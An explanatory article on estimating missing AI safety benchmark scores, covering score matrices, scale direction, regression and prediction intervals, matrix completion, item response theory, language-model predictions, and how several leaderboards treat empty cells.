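# Estimating Missing AI Safety Scores from Other Benchmark Results

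## What a missing safety score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Capability benchmarks test what an AI model can do, such as solving mathematics problems or writing working code. Safety benchmarks test how it behaves, such as whether it lies under pressure or helps a user who wants to commit a crime. Leaderboards gather the scores of many models and often rank them by a composite score, which combines each model's scores into one number.

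Almost no leaderboard has a result for every model on every benchmark. Some operators fill in missing results with estimated scores, which they predict from a model's other results. Statisticians call this imputation. A measured score comes from running the model on the benchmark. Some general capability leaderboards publish estimated scores, but no dedicated safety leaderboard is known to do so. How trustworthy estimated safety scores are is therefore largely an open question.

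### The score matrix

A score matrix is a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. This one uses invented numbers, all in percent:

| Model | Mathematics problems solved | Coding tasks solved | Harmful requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 94 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| C | 70 | – | 85 | 40 |
| D | 85 | 75 | 92 | – |

Fourteen of the sixteen cells hold a measured score, so the matrix's coverage is 87.5 percent. The two missing scores are C's for coding and D's for resistance to attack.

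Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, define the problem formally for language-processing systems in general. There are N systems and T tasks, but only N<sub>t</sub> of the systems have a score on task t. The goal is to rank all N systems using these incomplete scores. If no scores are missing, an evaluator can average the scores or add up the ranks. If some are missing, evaluators usually drop the incomplete systems or ignore the incomplete tasks, but Himmi and colleagues warn that both can bias the result.

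### What safety benchmarks report

In late 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University tried to establish a standard set of safety benchmarks in *HELM Safety*. They started from a survey that had counted 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Developers who reported safety results mostly chose their own narrow set of benchmarks. *HELM Safety* ran five existing benchmarks on the same 24 models and published all 120 scores, so its table has no missing entries.

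Of the five, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench consist of plain or adversarial requests for harm. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 requests so obviously dangerous that a safe model should refuse every one, and HarmBench has several hundred harder ones. AnthropicRedTeam draws on conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers. BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Docker process (stop a computer program). A model that refuses the harmless requests is over-refusing. Without a column like this, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale Labs, addresses the same problem by pairing each adversarial prompt with a similar harmless one.

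Resisting attacks is different from refusing a plain request. Kaiyom and colleagues added automatically generated text to HarmBench prompts to break models' safeguards, and scores fell by 25.9 percent on average. Truthfulness also needs its own tests. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, reports one that measures how often a model includes false information in a summary. The top 15 models on the test's leaderboard did so between 1.8 and 5.4 percent of the time.

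HELM Safety grew to 81 models, but it stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboard when HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* took effect on June 1, 2026. Volunteers keep the code and leaderboards available, but a model released since then has no HELM Safety scores unless somebody runs the tests independently. The suite had also lost much of its ability to separate good models from better ones. Stanford HAI found that most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on its scale of 0 to 1, although the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, lists a Mistral model at 0.67.

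### Which way is better

HELM Safety converts all its scores so that higher means less risk. The Risk Index from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, averages six tests on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* named Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model, with a score of 33.6. The Future of Life Institute prints both kinds of table a few pages apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scores 0.96 in the table where higher is safer and 34.80 in the one where lower is safer, and both are good results.

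Anyone who combines columns has to turn them the same way first. In the invented matrix, a high refusal rate is good and a high rate of successful attacks is bad. A careless average of the two raw columns gives C 62.5, A 62 and B 55. C, the least safe of the three on both tests, comes out on top. The remedy is to subtract the attack figure from 100, which gives a resistance score of 70 for A, 80 for B and 60 for C. The averages are then 82, 85 and 72.5, and B leads. For scales with other end points the general formula is

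aligned score = (score − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible),

which runs from 0 to 1 whichever way the original ran.

A score's label can be misleading about whether higher is better. One of the six tests in the Risk Index concerns dangerous questions about viruses. The Future of Life Institute defines the score on this test as the rate at which models refuse, which would make a high number good, but enters it in a table where lower is better. The Center for AI Safety describes the same test as a measure of how useful a model is at answering such questions, which fits the table. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common file format for evaluation results, with a field for whether higher or lower scores are better. It gives the example of 0.31, which is a good score on a toxicity measure but a poor one on a coding test.

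### Why a cell is empty

Some safety scores are missing because nobody ran the test. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed HELM Safety results for six companies' models and wrote "Model not evaluated" for Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The usual causes, according to Himmi and colleagues, are benchmarks that take too long, models that cost too much to run, private data, and specialist datasets that few people know how to process.

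In other cases a result exists but has not been published. According to Stanford HAI, leading developers run internal safety evaluations but rarely disclose results on benchmarks that outsiders could compare. These gaps deserve more suspicion, because a developer who has seen the score can decide whether to publish it.

A third kind of cell is empty only on a strict reading, because a score exists for another version of the model or from a test under different conditions. In a companion table for AIR-Bench, another safety benchmark, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported scores for Z.ai and Alibaba, but these were for GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3 235B. In their survey of existing coverage, Kaiyom and colleagues used a half-filled circle when testers had evaluated only a previous version of the model.

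Different test conditions are harder to spot because the benchmark keeps its name. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page notes that HELM puts each harmful request to the model directly and grades the reply with its own classifier. The original HarmBench wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and uses a different classifier, so a score from one does not fill a gap in the other. XSTest has the same problem. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page records that the original used a four-level scale, with human annotators as well as a model as judge.

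Capability benchmarks give an idea of how large such differences can be. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on a coding benchmark with one set of supporting software and 55.4 percent with another. The comparison table in *Rufus-Air* (2026), a paper on training an open language model, takes scores from several kinds of source in a fixed order of preference. One model in the table, GPT-OSS-120B, scores 58.29 on a conversation benchmark in a report by the chipmaker NVIDIA and 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compared reported scores across 635 benchmarks of all kinds. Where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, the scores diverged by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. Such a check is seldom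 possible, because 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one organisation.

A dash in a table usually does not show which of these situations applies. The 2026 Index lists "Not available" for Meta's model Muse Spark on all four of its safety suites, which could mean that nobody ran the tests or that somebody ran them and kept the results private. A test that is run can also produce incomplete results. Most safety benchmarks use a language model to grade the answers, and the grader may refuse to grade some of them because of their content. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge of one model's HarmBench answers, it graded only 72.8 percent of them.

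### Four ways to treat the gap

Suppose an operator wants to rank the four invented models on safety by averaging their refusal and attack resistance scores. A averages 82, B averages 85 and C averages 72.5. D's place in the ranking depends on how the operator treats its empty cell.

| Treatment of D's empty cell | Attack resistance used | D's composite score | D's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave D unranked | none | none | none |
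| Average what is available | none | 92 | 1st |
| Assign a fixed value: zero | 0 | 46 | 4th |
| Assign a fixed value: the average of A, B and C | 70 | 81 | 3rd |
| Predict the score | 75 | 83.5 | 2nd |

The prediction in the last row uses a very crude method. D lies halfway between A and B in mathematics, coding and refusal, so the operator guesses that it lies halfway between them in attack resistance too. Real methods are more elaborate, but they also rely on patterns that models share. If D scored 40 for attack resistance in a later test, its composite would be 66 and it would rank last.

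Leaving D unranked is the cautious choice, but it gives the reader no information about D. Averaging only the available scores favors a model that lacks a score on a hard test. In the example, every model with both scores has a higher refusal score than resistance score, so D's average is higher simply because it has no resistance score. Filling in a zero has the opposite effect, because it gives an untested model the lowest possible score.

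The 2026 Index gives an example of averaging only the available scores. Its table of the Risk Index tests has no result for Alibaba's model on Agent Red Teaming, which measures how often attacks on AI agents succeed. The model's average of 56.32 is the mean of its other five scores and places Alibaba fifth of eight companies. The other seven companies' models scored between 41.50 (best) and 90.91 (worst) on the missing test. Alibaba would have placed fourth with an average of 53.9 if its model had matched the best score, and seventh with an average of 62.1 if it had matched the worst.

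A reader cannot tell whether a reported zero is a real score, a placeholder or the result of a failed run. The same Index gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.00 on BBQ, the bias test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 0.96 half a year earlier. That looks more like a technical fault than a collapse in behaviour. The zero was evidently treated as missing, because the average printed for the model, 0.87, is the mean of its other four HELM Safety scores. Counting the zero would have lowered the average to 0.70 and moved Google from joint fourth to seventh of eight.

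### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Prediction can work only if scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Researchers usually measure how closely they do with one of two numbers, each ranging from −1 to 1.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one benchmark is on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical. For each model, one takes its distance from the average on the first benchmark and its distance from the average on the second, and multiplies the two. The sum of these products, divided by a term for the spread of both columns, is the correlation:

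r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it measures only whether the two benchmarks put the models in the same order.

If four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on one test and 50, 52, 54 and 98 on another, their order is identical, so the Spearman correlation is exactly 1. The Pearson correlation is only 0.82, because the last model is far above the line through the first three. Somebody could use the first test to tell which model is safer, but an estimate of a missing score on the second could be off by tens of points. If lower scores are better on one of the tests and nobody has reversed its scale to match the other, both correlations change sign.

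Two benchmarks can have a Pearson correlation of 1 even if every model scores 30 points lower on one than on the other. A correlation also describes a whole group of models, so it can be high even when the estimates for some of them are far off. Kaiyom and colleagues published HarmBench scores for nine models with and without the automated attack. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores works out to 0.86 and the Spearman correlation to 0.77, which most people would call strong. Yet GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than the smaller Llama 3 8B on the plain requests (0.898 to 0.727) and lower under attack (0.602 to 0.630).

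## How a missing score is estimated

Linear regression is the simplest way to turn a correlation into an estimate. It fits a straight line to the scores of models tested on two benchmarks, then uses that line to estimate a model's missing score on one benchmark from its score on the other. Other methods use more of the score matrix, answers to individual questions, or text about the benchmark that a language model has processed.

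### Regression on a related benchmark

In this invented example, four models have scores on both benchmark X and safety benchmark Y. A fifth model scored 75 on X, but its score on Y is missing.

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Y according to the line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 | 70.8 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 73.6 | −3.6 |
| 3 | 70 | 80 | 76.4 | +3.6 |
| 4 | 80 | 78 | 79.2 | −1.2 |
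| 5 | 75 | – | 77.8 | unknown |

Regression picks the line that makes the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible. Its slope is

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 140 / 500 = 0.28,

so ten more points on X go with 2.8 more points on Y. The line passes through the two averages, 65 for X and 75 for Y. The fifth model is 10 points above average on X, so its estimated score is 75 + 0.28 × 10 = 77.8. The correlation between the benchmarks is about 0.76.

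An estimate of 77.8 looks precise. To find out how precise it is, one can calculate a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true score with a stated probability. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a lesson from an online statistics course, gives the formula:

ŷ ± t × √[MSE × (1 + 1/n + (x<sub>new</sub> − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)]

Here ŷ is the estimate, n is the number of models with both scores, and x<sub>new</sub> is the fifth model's score on X. MSE, the mean squared error, measures how far the models' scores are from the line. It equals the sum of the squared gaps divided by n − 2, or 28.8 / 2 = 14.4. The multiplier t depends on n − 2 and the chosen probability, and is 4.30 for four models and 95 percent.

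Inside the round brackets, the 1 represents the scatter of individual models around the line, and 1/n represents uncertainty about the line's height. The last term represents uncertainty about the line's slope, and it grows as the new model's score on X gets further from the average. In the example, the three terms add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 1.45. The margin is 4.30 × √(14.4 × 1.45), or 19.7 points, so the interval runs from about 58 to 97, which is much wider than the 70 to 80 range of the four known scores on Y.

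Most of that width comes from the multiplier. Fitting a line to four points uses up two of them, one for the height and one for the slope, which leaves only two for estimating how much models scatter around it. An estimate based on so little data may be far too low, so the multiplier is large to compensate. With dozens of models, the multiplier falls to about 2. If 40 models scattered in the same way around the same line, the interval would be about 70 to 86. Thousands more would hardly narrow it further, because the 1 in the brackets stays the same. It represents the scatter of individual models around the line, which remains however precisely the line is known.

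Four models are also too few to trust the correlation itself. If the two benchmarks were unrelated, four models would still show a correlation of 0.76 or stronger, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. Ignoring X and guessing the average of the four Y scores would give an interval of about 58 to 92, which is narrower than the regression interval.

According to Penn State, the formula also requires that the relationship be linear, that the errors be independent, normally distributed and equally spread, and that the new model's score on X lie within the range of the earlier models' scores. Safety scores can easily break these conditions. Where most models score close to 100, errors cannot be symmetric. Models from one developer may share quirks, in which case their errors are not independent. A new model may also score higher on X than every earlier one. If the fifth model had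 scored 95 on X, its estimate would be 83.4 and its interval would run from 55 to 112, past the end of the scale.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) uses 34 models from 10 developers to predict scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from scores on a software engineering benchmark. Both benchmarks measure capability. To account for similarities between models from the same developer, the paper leaves out all of one developer's models, fits a line to the rest and predicts the scores of those left out.

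### Regression on several benchmarks

A model with a missing score usually has several other scores, which can be used to estimate the missing one. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compares twelve ways of predicting scores on a matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, most of which measure capability. One method fits a separate line from each of the three to seven most closely related benchmarks, then averages the predictions, giving more weight to the lines that fit better. Fitting all the predictors jointly is more common, but many pairs of benchmarks in this matrix had only 5 to 12 models in common. The method skips any pair with fewer than five, so it would have left the fifth model's cell in the example empty.

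A joint regression has the advantage that it does not count the same evidence twice. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, uses one that needs only the averages, spreads and correlations of the benchmarks:

ẑ<sub>T</sub> = R<sub>TA</sub> (R<sub>AA</sub> + λI)<sup>−1</sup> z<sub>A</sub>

The known scores z<sub>A</sub> and the estimates ẑ<sub>T</sub> are standardized, meaning each is the score minus the benchmark's average, divided by the benchmark's standard deviation. R<sub>AA</sub> contains the correlations among the benchmarks with known scores, and R<sub>TA</sub> contains the correlations between the benchmarks with missing scores and those with known scores. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant, 0.01, that keeps the weights stable.

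Suppose two known benchmarks each correlate 0.7 with the missing one and 0.9 with each other. Leaving λ aside, the formula gives each a weight of 0.37. Because the two are near-duplicates, together they explain 52 percent of the variation in the missing benchmark, only slightly more than the 49 percent either would explain alone.

If a benchmark's correlations with the known benchmarks are all close to zero, the formula's weights are too, and every model's estimate is close to the average score on that benchmark. Such an estimate contains almost no information about the individual model, even though it looks like any other number in a table.

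The correlation between two benchmarks can be estimated from the models that have scores on both, even if the matrix has gaps. But there may be too few such models to estimate it accurately. For this reason, Smola calls a version of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, "estimation-limited."

### Averaging over similar models

Regression compares columns of the matrix. One can also compare rows, by finding the models most like the one with the gap and averaging their scores on the missing benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos measure the distance between models m and m′ as

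Δ(m, m′) = √[Σ(x<sub>mb</sub> − x<sub>m′b</sub>)² / N],

where x<sub>mb</sub> is model m's score on benchmark b and the sum runs over the N benchmarks on which both models have scores. They ignore pairs with fewer than three benchmarks in common. They also standardize the columns first, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate the distance.

In the invented matrix from the previous section, model D has no score for attack resistance. On mathematics, coding and refusal, it differs from A by 5, 5 and 2 points, and from B by the same amounts, so its distance from each is √[(25 + 25 + 4) / 3], or about 4.2. C is excluded because it shares only two scores with D. The estimate for D is the average of A's resistance score of 70 and B's of 80, which is 75, the same figure the operator guessed earlier.

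This method requires models that are alike on the known benchmarks to be alike on the missing one, though the relationship need not be a straight line. It also cannot predict a record high or low, because an average always lies between the highest and lowest scores that go into it. A model that is safer or more dangerous than all its neighbours will therefore get an estimate that is too moderate.

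Methods other than averaging also depend on similar models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested eleven methods on 19 benchmarks. Their task was easier than estimating a missing score, because each new model had already answered up to 50 of the benchmark's questions. When the new models resembled the old ones, a regression on a random sample of questions cut the error by 37 percent on average, compared with reporting the share of sampled questions answered correctly. When the methods learned from weaker models and had to predict the strongest ones, most did no better than reporting that share.

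Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar when they predicted scores from other benchmarks. Their errors grew when they removed every model whose scores correlated at 0.95 or more with the target model's. Removing the other models from the same developer had no clear effect. Models with similar scores therefore seem more useful for prediction than models from the same developer, at least on their data.

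### Completing the whole matrix

Matrix completion estimates a missing score using the table's rows and columns together. Recommender systems use it on tables in which the rows are users, the columns are films and most of the ratings are missing. The method assumes that a few latent factors, unobserved traits that make scores rise and fall together, account for most of the variation in the table. The number of factors is called the rank. With a rank of 2, it estimates every score from two numbers for the model and two for the benchmark.

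BenchPress, the predictor that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built, works in four stages. It first applies the logit transform to every percentage score s:

logit(s) = log(s / (100 − s))

This stretches the ends of the scale, where scores bunch together. Going from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.20 on the new scale, while going from 90 to 95 percent adds 0.75. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 would become infinite, so BenchPress first moves them slightly inward. It leaves ratings that are not percentages unchanged. It then standardizes each column using the known scores.

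The third stage is the actual prediction:

x̂<sub>mb</sub> = x̄ + (x̄<sub>m·</sub> − x̄) + (x̄<sub>·b</sub> − x̄) + u<sub>m1</sub>v<sub>b1</sub> + u<sub>m2</sub>v<sub>b2</sub>

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x̂<sub>mb</sub> | predicted score of model m on benchmark b, after the two transformations |
| x̄ | average of all known scores (the global level) |
| x̄<sub>m·</sub> − x̄ | how far model m's average lies above or below the global level (the model offset) |
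| x̄<sub>·b</sub> − x̄ | the same for benchmark b (the benchmark offset) |
| u<sub>m1</sub>, u<sub>m2</sub> | model m's values on the two factors |
| v<sub>b1</sub>, v<sub>b2</sub> | benchmark b's values on the two factors |

The model offset measures how good a model is overall, and the benchmark offset measures how easy a benchmark is. The last two terms, the rank-2 correction, capture the remaining differences, such as a model doing better at coding than its general level suggests. Standardizing has already set each column's average to zero, so the global level and the benchmark offsets are also zero. The last stage adds the benchmark's difficulty back.

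BenchPress chooses the u and v values that minimize

Σ(x<sub>mb</sub> − x̂<sub>mb</sub>)² + λ(Σu² + Σv²),

where x<sub>mb</sub> is the known transformed score and the first sum runs over the known cells only. The second part is a penalty on large values, with λ = 0.1. No direct formula gives the best u and v together, because they multiply each other. If the v values stay fixed, however, finding a model's two u values is an ordinary regression. Alternating least squares starts from random values, solves for every u with v fixed, then for every v with u fixed, and repeats. The result can depend on the starting values, so BenchPress averages ten runs.

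The last stage undoes the standardization and then the logit. Suppose a benchmark's logit scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. If a model's offset is 0.6 and the correction for this benchmark is −0.4, then x̂ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Undoing the standardization gives 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.66, and undoing the logit gives 100 / (1 + e<sup>−1.66</sup>), or 84 percent. Without the correction, the estimate would be 88 percent.

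Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because a third made predictions of hidden scores worse. BenchPress's median error in those tests was 4.6 points, on data made up mainly of capability scores. The first factor is close to general capability, and all 133 benchmarks are related to it in the same direction. The column labelled "Safety" is among the five most weakly related to that factor. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one column and the analysis used the completed matrix, which includes estimated scores. Still, a benchmark that shares little with the others is the hardest for this method to estimate, because two factors fitted mostly to mathematics, coding and knowledge tests carry little information about it.

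A benchmark's subject is a poor guide to which other benchmarks help predict its scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions got worse when they removed the benchmarks that correlated at 0.85 or more with the target benchmark, but not measurably worse when they removed all the others in the target's category. Scores were also harder to predict on benchmarks with few known scores and on those where models' scores varied widely.

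A model with few known scores gets hardly any correction, because the penalty pulls its u values toward zero unless its known scores pull them away. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, which applied a related method, probabilistic matrix factorization, to 108 models that process images and text. Predictions for models with very few scores drifted toward the average. When fewer than 10 percent of the cells held a score, the basic version of the method did worse than simply predicting the average.

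Public benchmark data are often sparse. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found scores for only 15 percent of the model-benchmark pairs in the Every Eval Ever collection, and 59 percent of the pairs of models had no benchmark in common. They also removed results from a complete set of HELM capability scores for ten models. When they kept 20 percent of the tasks instead of half, the average error of low-rank completion rose from 0.139 to 0.208 on a scale of 0 to 1. Their method, which compares the text of models' answers to similar questions, had an average error of 0.171 on the sparser data, but it requires stored answers, which a table of scores does not contain.

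More flexible methods are not always better. In Smola's tests, low-rank completion did not significantly beat the joint regression, and a neural network pretrained to fill in tables did far worse. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) describes MatrixFormer, a newer network of that type that predicts the gaps in a partly filled matrix without further training.

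Matrix completion has no simple equivalent of the interval formula for a single line. Zhao and colleagues draw hundreds of plausible sets of factors and use the spread of the resulting estimates as the uncertainty. They suggest running the most uncertain tests first. BenchPress trains a second, smaller model on hidden scores to predict how wrong each estimate is likely to be. The smaller model's inputs include how much several prediction methods disagree and how many scores are known for the AI model and the benchmark. BenchPress then adjusts the width of its 90 percent interval to fit the errors on hidden scores. This avoids assuming that errors are normally distributed, but the interval has 90 percent coverage only for missing scores that resemble the hidden ones.

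### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from the statistics of human exams. It works with answers to single questions, called items, and with a hidden trait that makes some test-takers more likely to pass them. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Their two-parameter formula gives the probability that model m passes item j:

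P(x<sub>mj</sub> = 1) = σ(a<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>m</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

A pass, x<sub>mj</sub> = 1, is a response that earns credit on the benchmark. On most of the eight benchmarks, a model passes by refusing a harmful request, but on a test of over-refusal it passes by answering a harmless one. The model's position on the hidden trait is θ<sub>m</sub>, which researchers call ability even when the trait is a tendency to refuse. The item's difficulty b<sub>j</sub> is the ability at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination a<sub>j</sub> determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point.

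Because the formula includes difficulty, models that answered different items can be compared on the same scale. Suppose one model answers only easy items, with difficulty −1, and another answers only hard ones, with difficulty 1. Every item has a discrimination of 1, and each model passes half of its items. Their pass rates are equal, but their abilities are −1 and 1. On an item of difficulty 0, the formula gives the first model a 27 percent chance of passing and the second a 73 percent chance.

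This only works if the difficulties are on one scale, which requires some models to have answered both sets of items. If none had, you could add 2 to the abilities of one group of models and to the difficulties of the items they answered without changing any predicted probability, so you couldn't tell from the answers alone which group was better.

Averaging the predicted probabilities over all of a benchmark's items gives an estimate of the full score. Researchers mostly do this to shorten a test. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) chose each question based on the model's earlier answers. They tested six safety benchmarks and needed only about 1 percent of the items on those whose items differed most in discrimination. The model still has to answer some of the benchmark's items. If it has answered none, its ability has to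 be estimated from other benchmarks, which must measure the same trait. That is a risky assumption for safety, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained only 47 percent of the variation across their eight benchmarks.

Item values are also unstable when there are too few models. If an item happens to separate the models perfectly, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, picked the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated most in one half, and measured their discrimination again in the other. Without a correction, the items kept only 38 percent of their discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 76 percent.

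The same curve can describe whole benchmarks, which is useful when only total scores are public. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted

score(m, b) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 capability benchmarks. C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty and α<sub>b</sub> is the steepness of its curve. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. An estimate for an empty cell follows from putting the three fitted values into the formula.

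Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures everything a model can do. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Any model with uneven abilities will get estimates that are too high where it is weak and too low where it is strong.

### Asking a language model

A language model can also supply the estimate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models on the missing benchmark and asked for the target model's score. They chose the five models whose scores correlated most closely with the target's, among those that shared at least five known benchmarks with it. One version of the prompt included the real names of the models and benchmarks, and another left them out. GPT-5.5 beat BenchPress only when the prompt included the names, so the advantage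 probably came from information about them in its training data. It may even have memorized some of the published scores, so a reader can't tell whether an estimate made this way is partly a recalled measurement.

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 predict scores without dataset names or the scores of similar models. They collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and wrote a description of each test. From the description alone, GPT-5 predicted the scores with an average error of about 15 points overall and 15.8 points for the 63 safety results from 2025. Always guessing the overall average would have been off by 21 to 23 points. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder.

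Asking a language model to predict a score from a benchmark's description is the only one of these methods that works when no model has a score on that benchmark. The benchmark doesn't need to resemble any column in a matrix, and there is no minimum number of shared models. But a language model will usually give a score when asked, so users lose the warning they get from a regression, which returns a wide interval or an empty cell when there are too few shared models.

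## What published leaderboards do with missing scores

Few leaderboards use the methods described above to fill in missing scores, and those that do mostly rank models by capability. Others infer a single general ability, leave the score blank, or report how much the missing score could change the total.

### RankedAGI predicts the missing results

RankedAGI is a capability leaderboard that publishes an overall score and composite scores for coding, reasoning, mathematics and agentic tasks (those in which a model acts on its own over many steps). In May 2026 its score matrix covered 212 models and 72 benchmarks, and only 16 percent of the 15,264 cells held a measured score. RankedAGI estimates the other 84 percent and calls these estimates "simulated values".

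Two estimators work on each empty cell. The local one finds the models that agree most closely with the target model on the benchmarks they share, then averages their scores on the missing benchmark, giving closer models more weight. It then corrects for how much stronger or weaker the target usually is than those models. The estimate can therefore lie outside the range of their scores, unlike a plain average.

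The global estimator is a form of matrix completion:

z<sub>mb</sub> ≈ bias<sub>m</sub> + θ<sub>m</sub> · V<sub>b</sub>

Here z<sub>mb</sub> is model m's score on benchmark b, expressed as a percentile of the scores on that benchmark. The bias is the model's general strength. The short vectors θ<sub>m</sub> and V<sub>b</sub> capture patterns such as one family of models doing unusually well on one kind of test. RankedAGI penalizes large vector values much more than a large bias, so a model with few results still gets a sensible estimate of general strength, without extreme predictions for particular kinds of test. It then converts the predicted percentile back into a score.

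The final estimate gives more weight to the local estimator when many models have taken the benchmark and to the global estimator when few have. RankedAGI also uses the global estimate as a floor, so similar but weaker models cannot lower a strong model's estimate below it. It added the floor because an older version of its method underrated strong models. This is reasonable for capability tests, but on a safety test, where a very capable model may behave worse than a weaker one, the floor would stop bad results among similar models from lowering the estimate below the global one.

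Each estimate gets a confidence between 0 and 1. It depends on how many similar models exist, how many models have taken the benchmark and how well the target model fits the pattern. RankedAGI leaves an estimate out of the composite if its confidence is below 0.35. Otherwise it gives the estimate a trust value of

trust = confidence × 0.75,

while a measured score has a trust of 1. Suppose a composite uses two benchmarks of equal relevance. A model has a measured score of 70 on one and an estimate of 90, with a confidence of 0.6, on the other. The trust in the estimate is 0.45, and the two combine to

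(70 × 1 + 90 × 0.45) / (1 + 0.45) = 110.5 / 1.45 = 76.2.

If the 90 were a measured score, the result would be 80. If the confidence were 0.3, the estimate would be excluded and the result would be 70.

In the full formula, a benchmark rated twice as relevant gets about 2.4 times the weight. Several versions of the same benchmark together count for at most 1.2 times as much as the strongest of them, so near-duplicates cannot dominate. The formula also pulls the composite toward a prior score, a starting assumption that matters most when there is little evidence about a model. RankedAGI does not give the prior's value, but if it were 50 with a weight of 0.5, the 76.2 in the example would fall to 69.5.

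RankedAGI states that real results always outweigh estimates. A single real result does outweigh a single estimate, but the matrix has more than five empty cells for every measured one. If every estimate had a confidence of 0.35, the lowest that counts, estimates would carry 58 percent of the total weight, and at 0.6 they would carry 70 percent. Both figures assume that all benchmarks are equally relevant and that no estimate falls below the cut-off, so the true share could be smaller. RankedAGI also says that simulated data does not inflate scores, but in the worked example the estimate raises the model's score six points above its only measured result.

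RankedAGI shows its estimates only after the reader switches on simulated data. They appear in faint or italic type, with a green, amber or red dot for confidence. RankedAGI checks its engine by hiding known scores and predicting them, but its description includes no error figures. According to that description, the estimates are most reliable for benchmarks that track general capability, and least reliable for unusual benchmarks and new models with little data. Estimates for a safety benchmark that does not track general capability would therefore be among the least reliable.

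### BenchLM changed its rule

BenchLM, another general leaderboard, has twice changed how it handles missing scores. It used to average whatever scores a model had, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max ranked below a cheaper model from the same family.

Suppose a flagship model scores 90 on an easy test and 50 on a hard one, for an average of 70. A cheaper model from the same developer scores 80 on the easy test and has no score on the hard one. If a leaderboard averages only the available scores, the cheaper model ranks higher with 80.

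On July 4, 2026, BenchLM began filling gaps with conservative values. If it gave the sibling in the example a 30 on the hard test, the sibling's average would fall to 55 and the order would be right. But the 30 is an assumption, and a strong untested model would be marked down in the same way as a weak one. BenchLM's later method widens the uncertainty around a model's score instead of filling in a low value. If the ranking shows that uncertainty alongside the score, readers can tell a model that did badly from one with too few results.

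### Estimates that stand in until the test is done

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, publishes a composite capability score called the Intelligence Index. Some of its model pages show an estimated score until the company completes its own evaluation. Raschka (2026) copies these scores, including the estimates, into an online gallery of language models, where readers can see an estimate without seeing the page that explains its status.

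The same gallery has a stricter rule for old scores. When the index moved from version 4.3.2 to version 5.0, Raschka entered "N/A" for any model without a published 5.0 score, even if it had an older one. The two versions have separate fields, so a score from one never fills a gap in the other.

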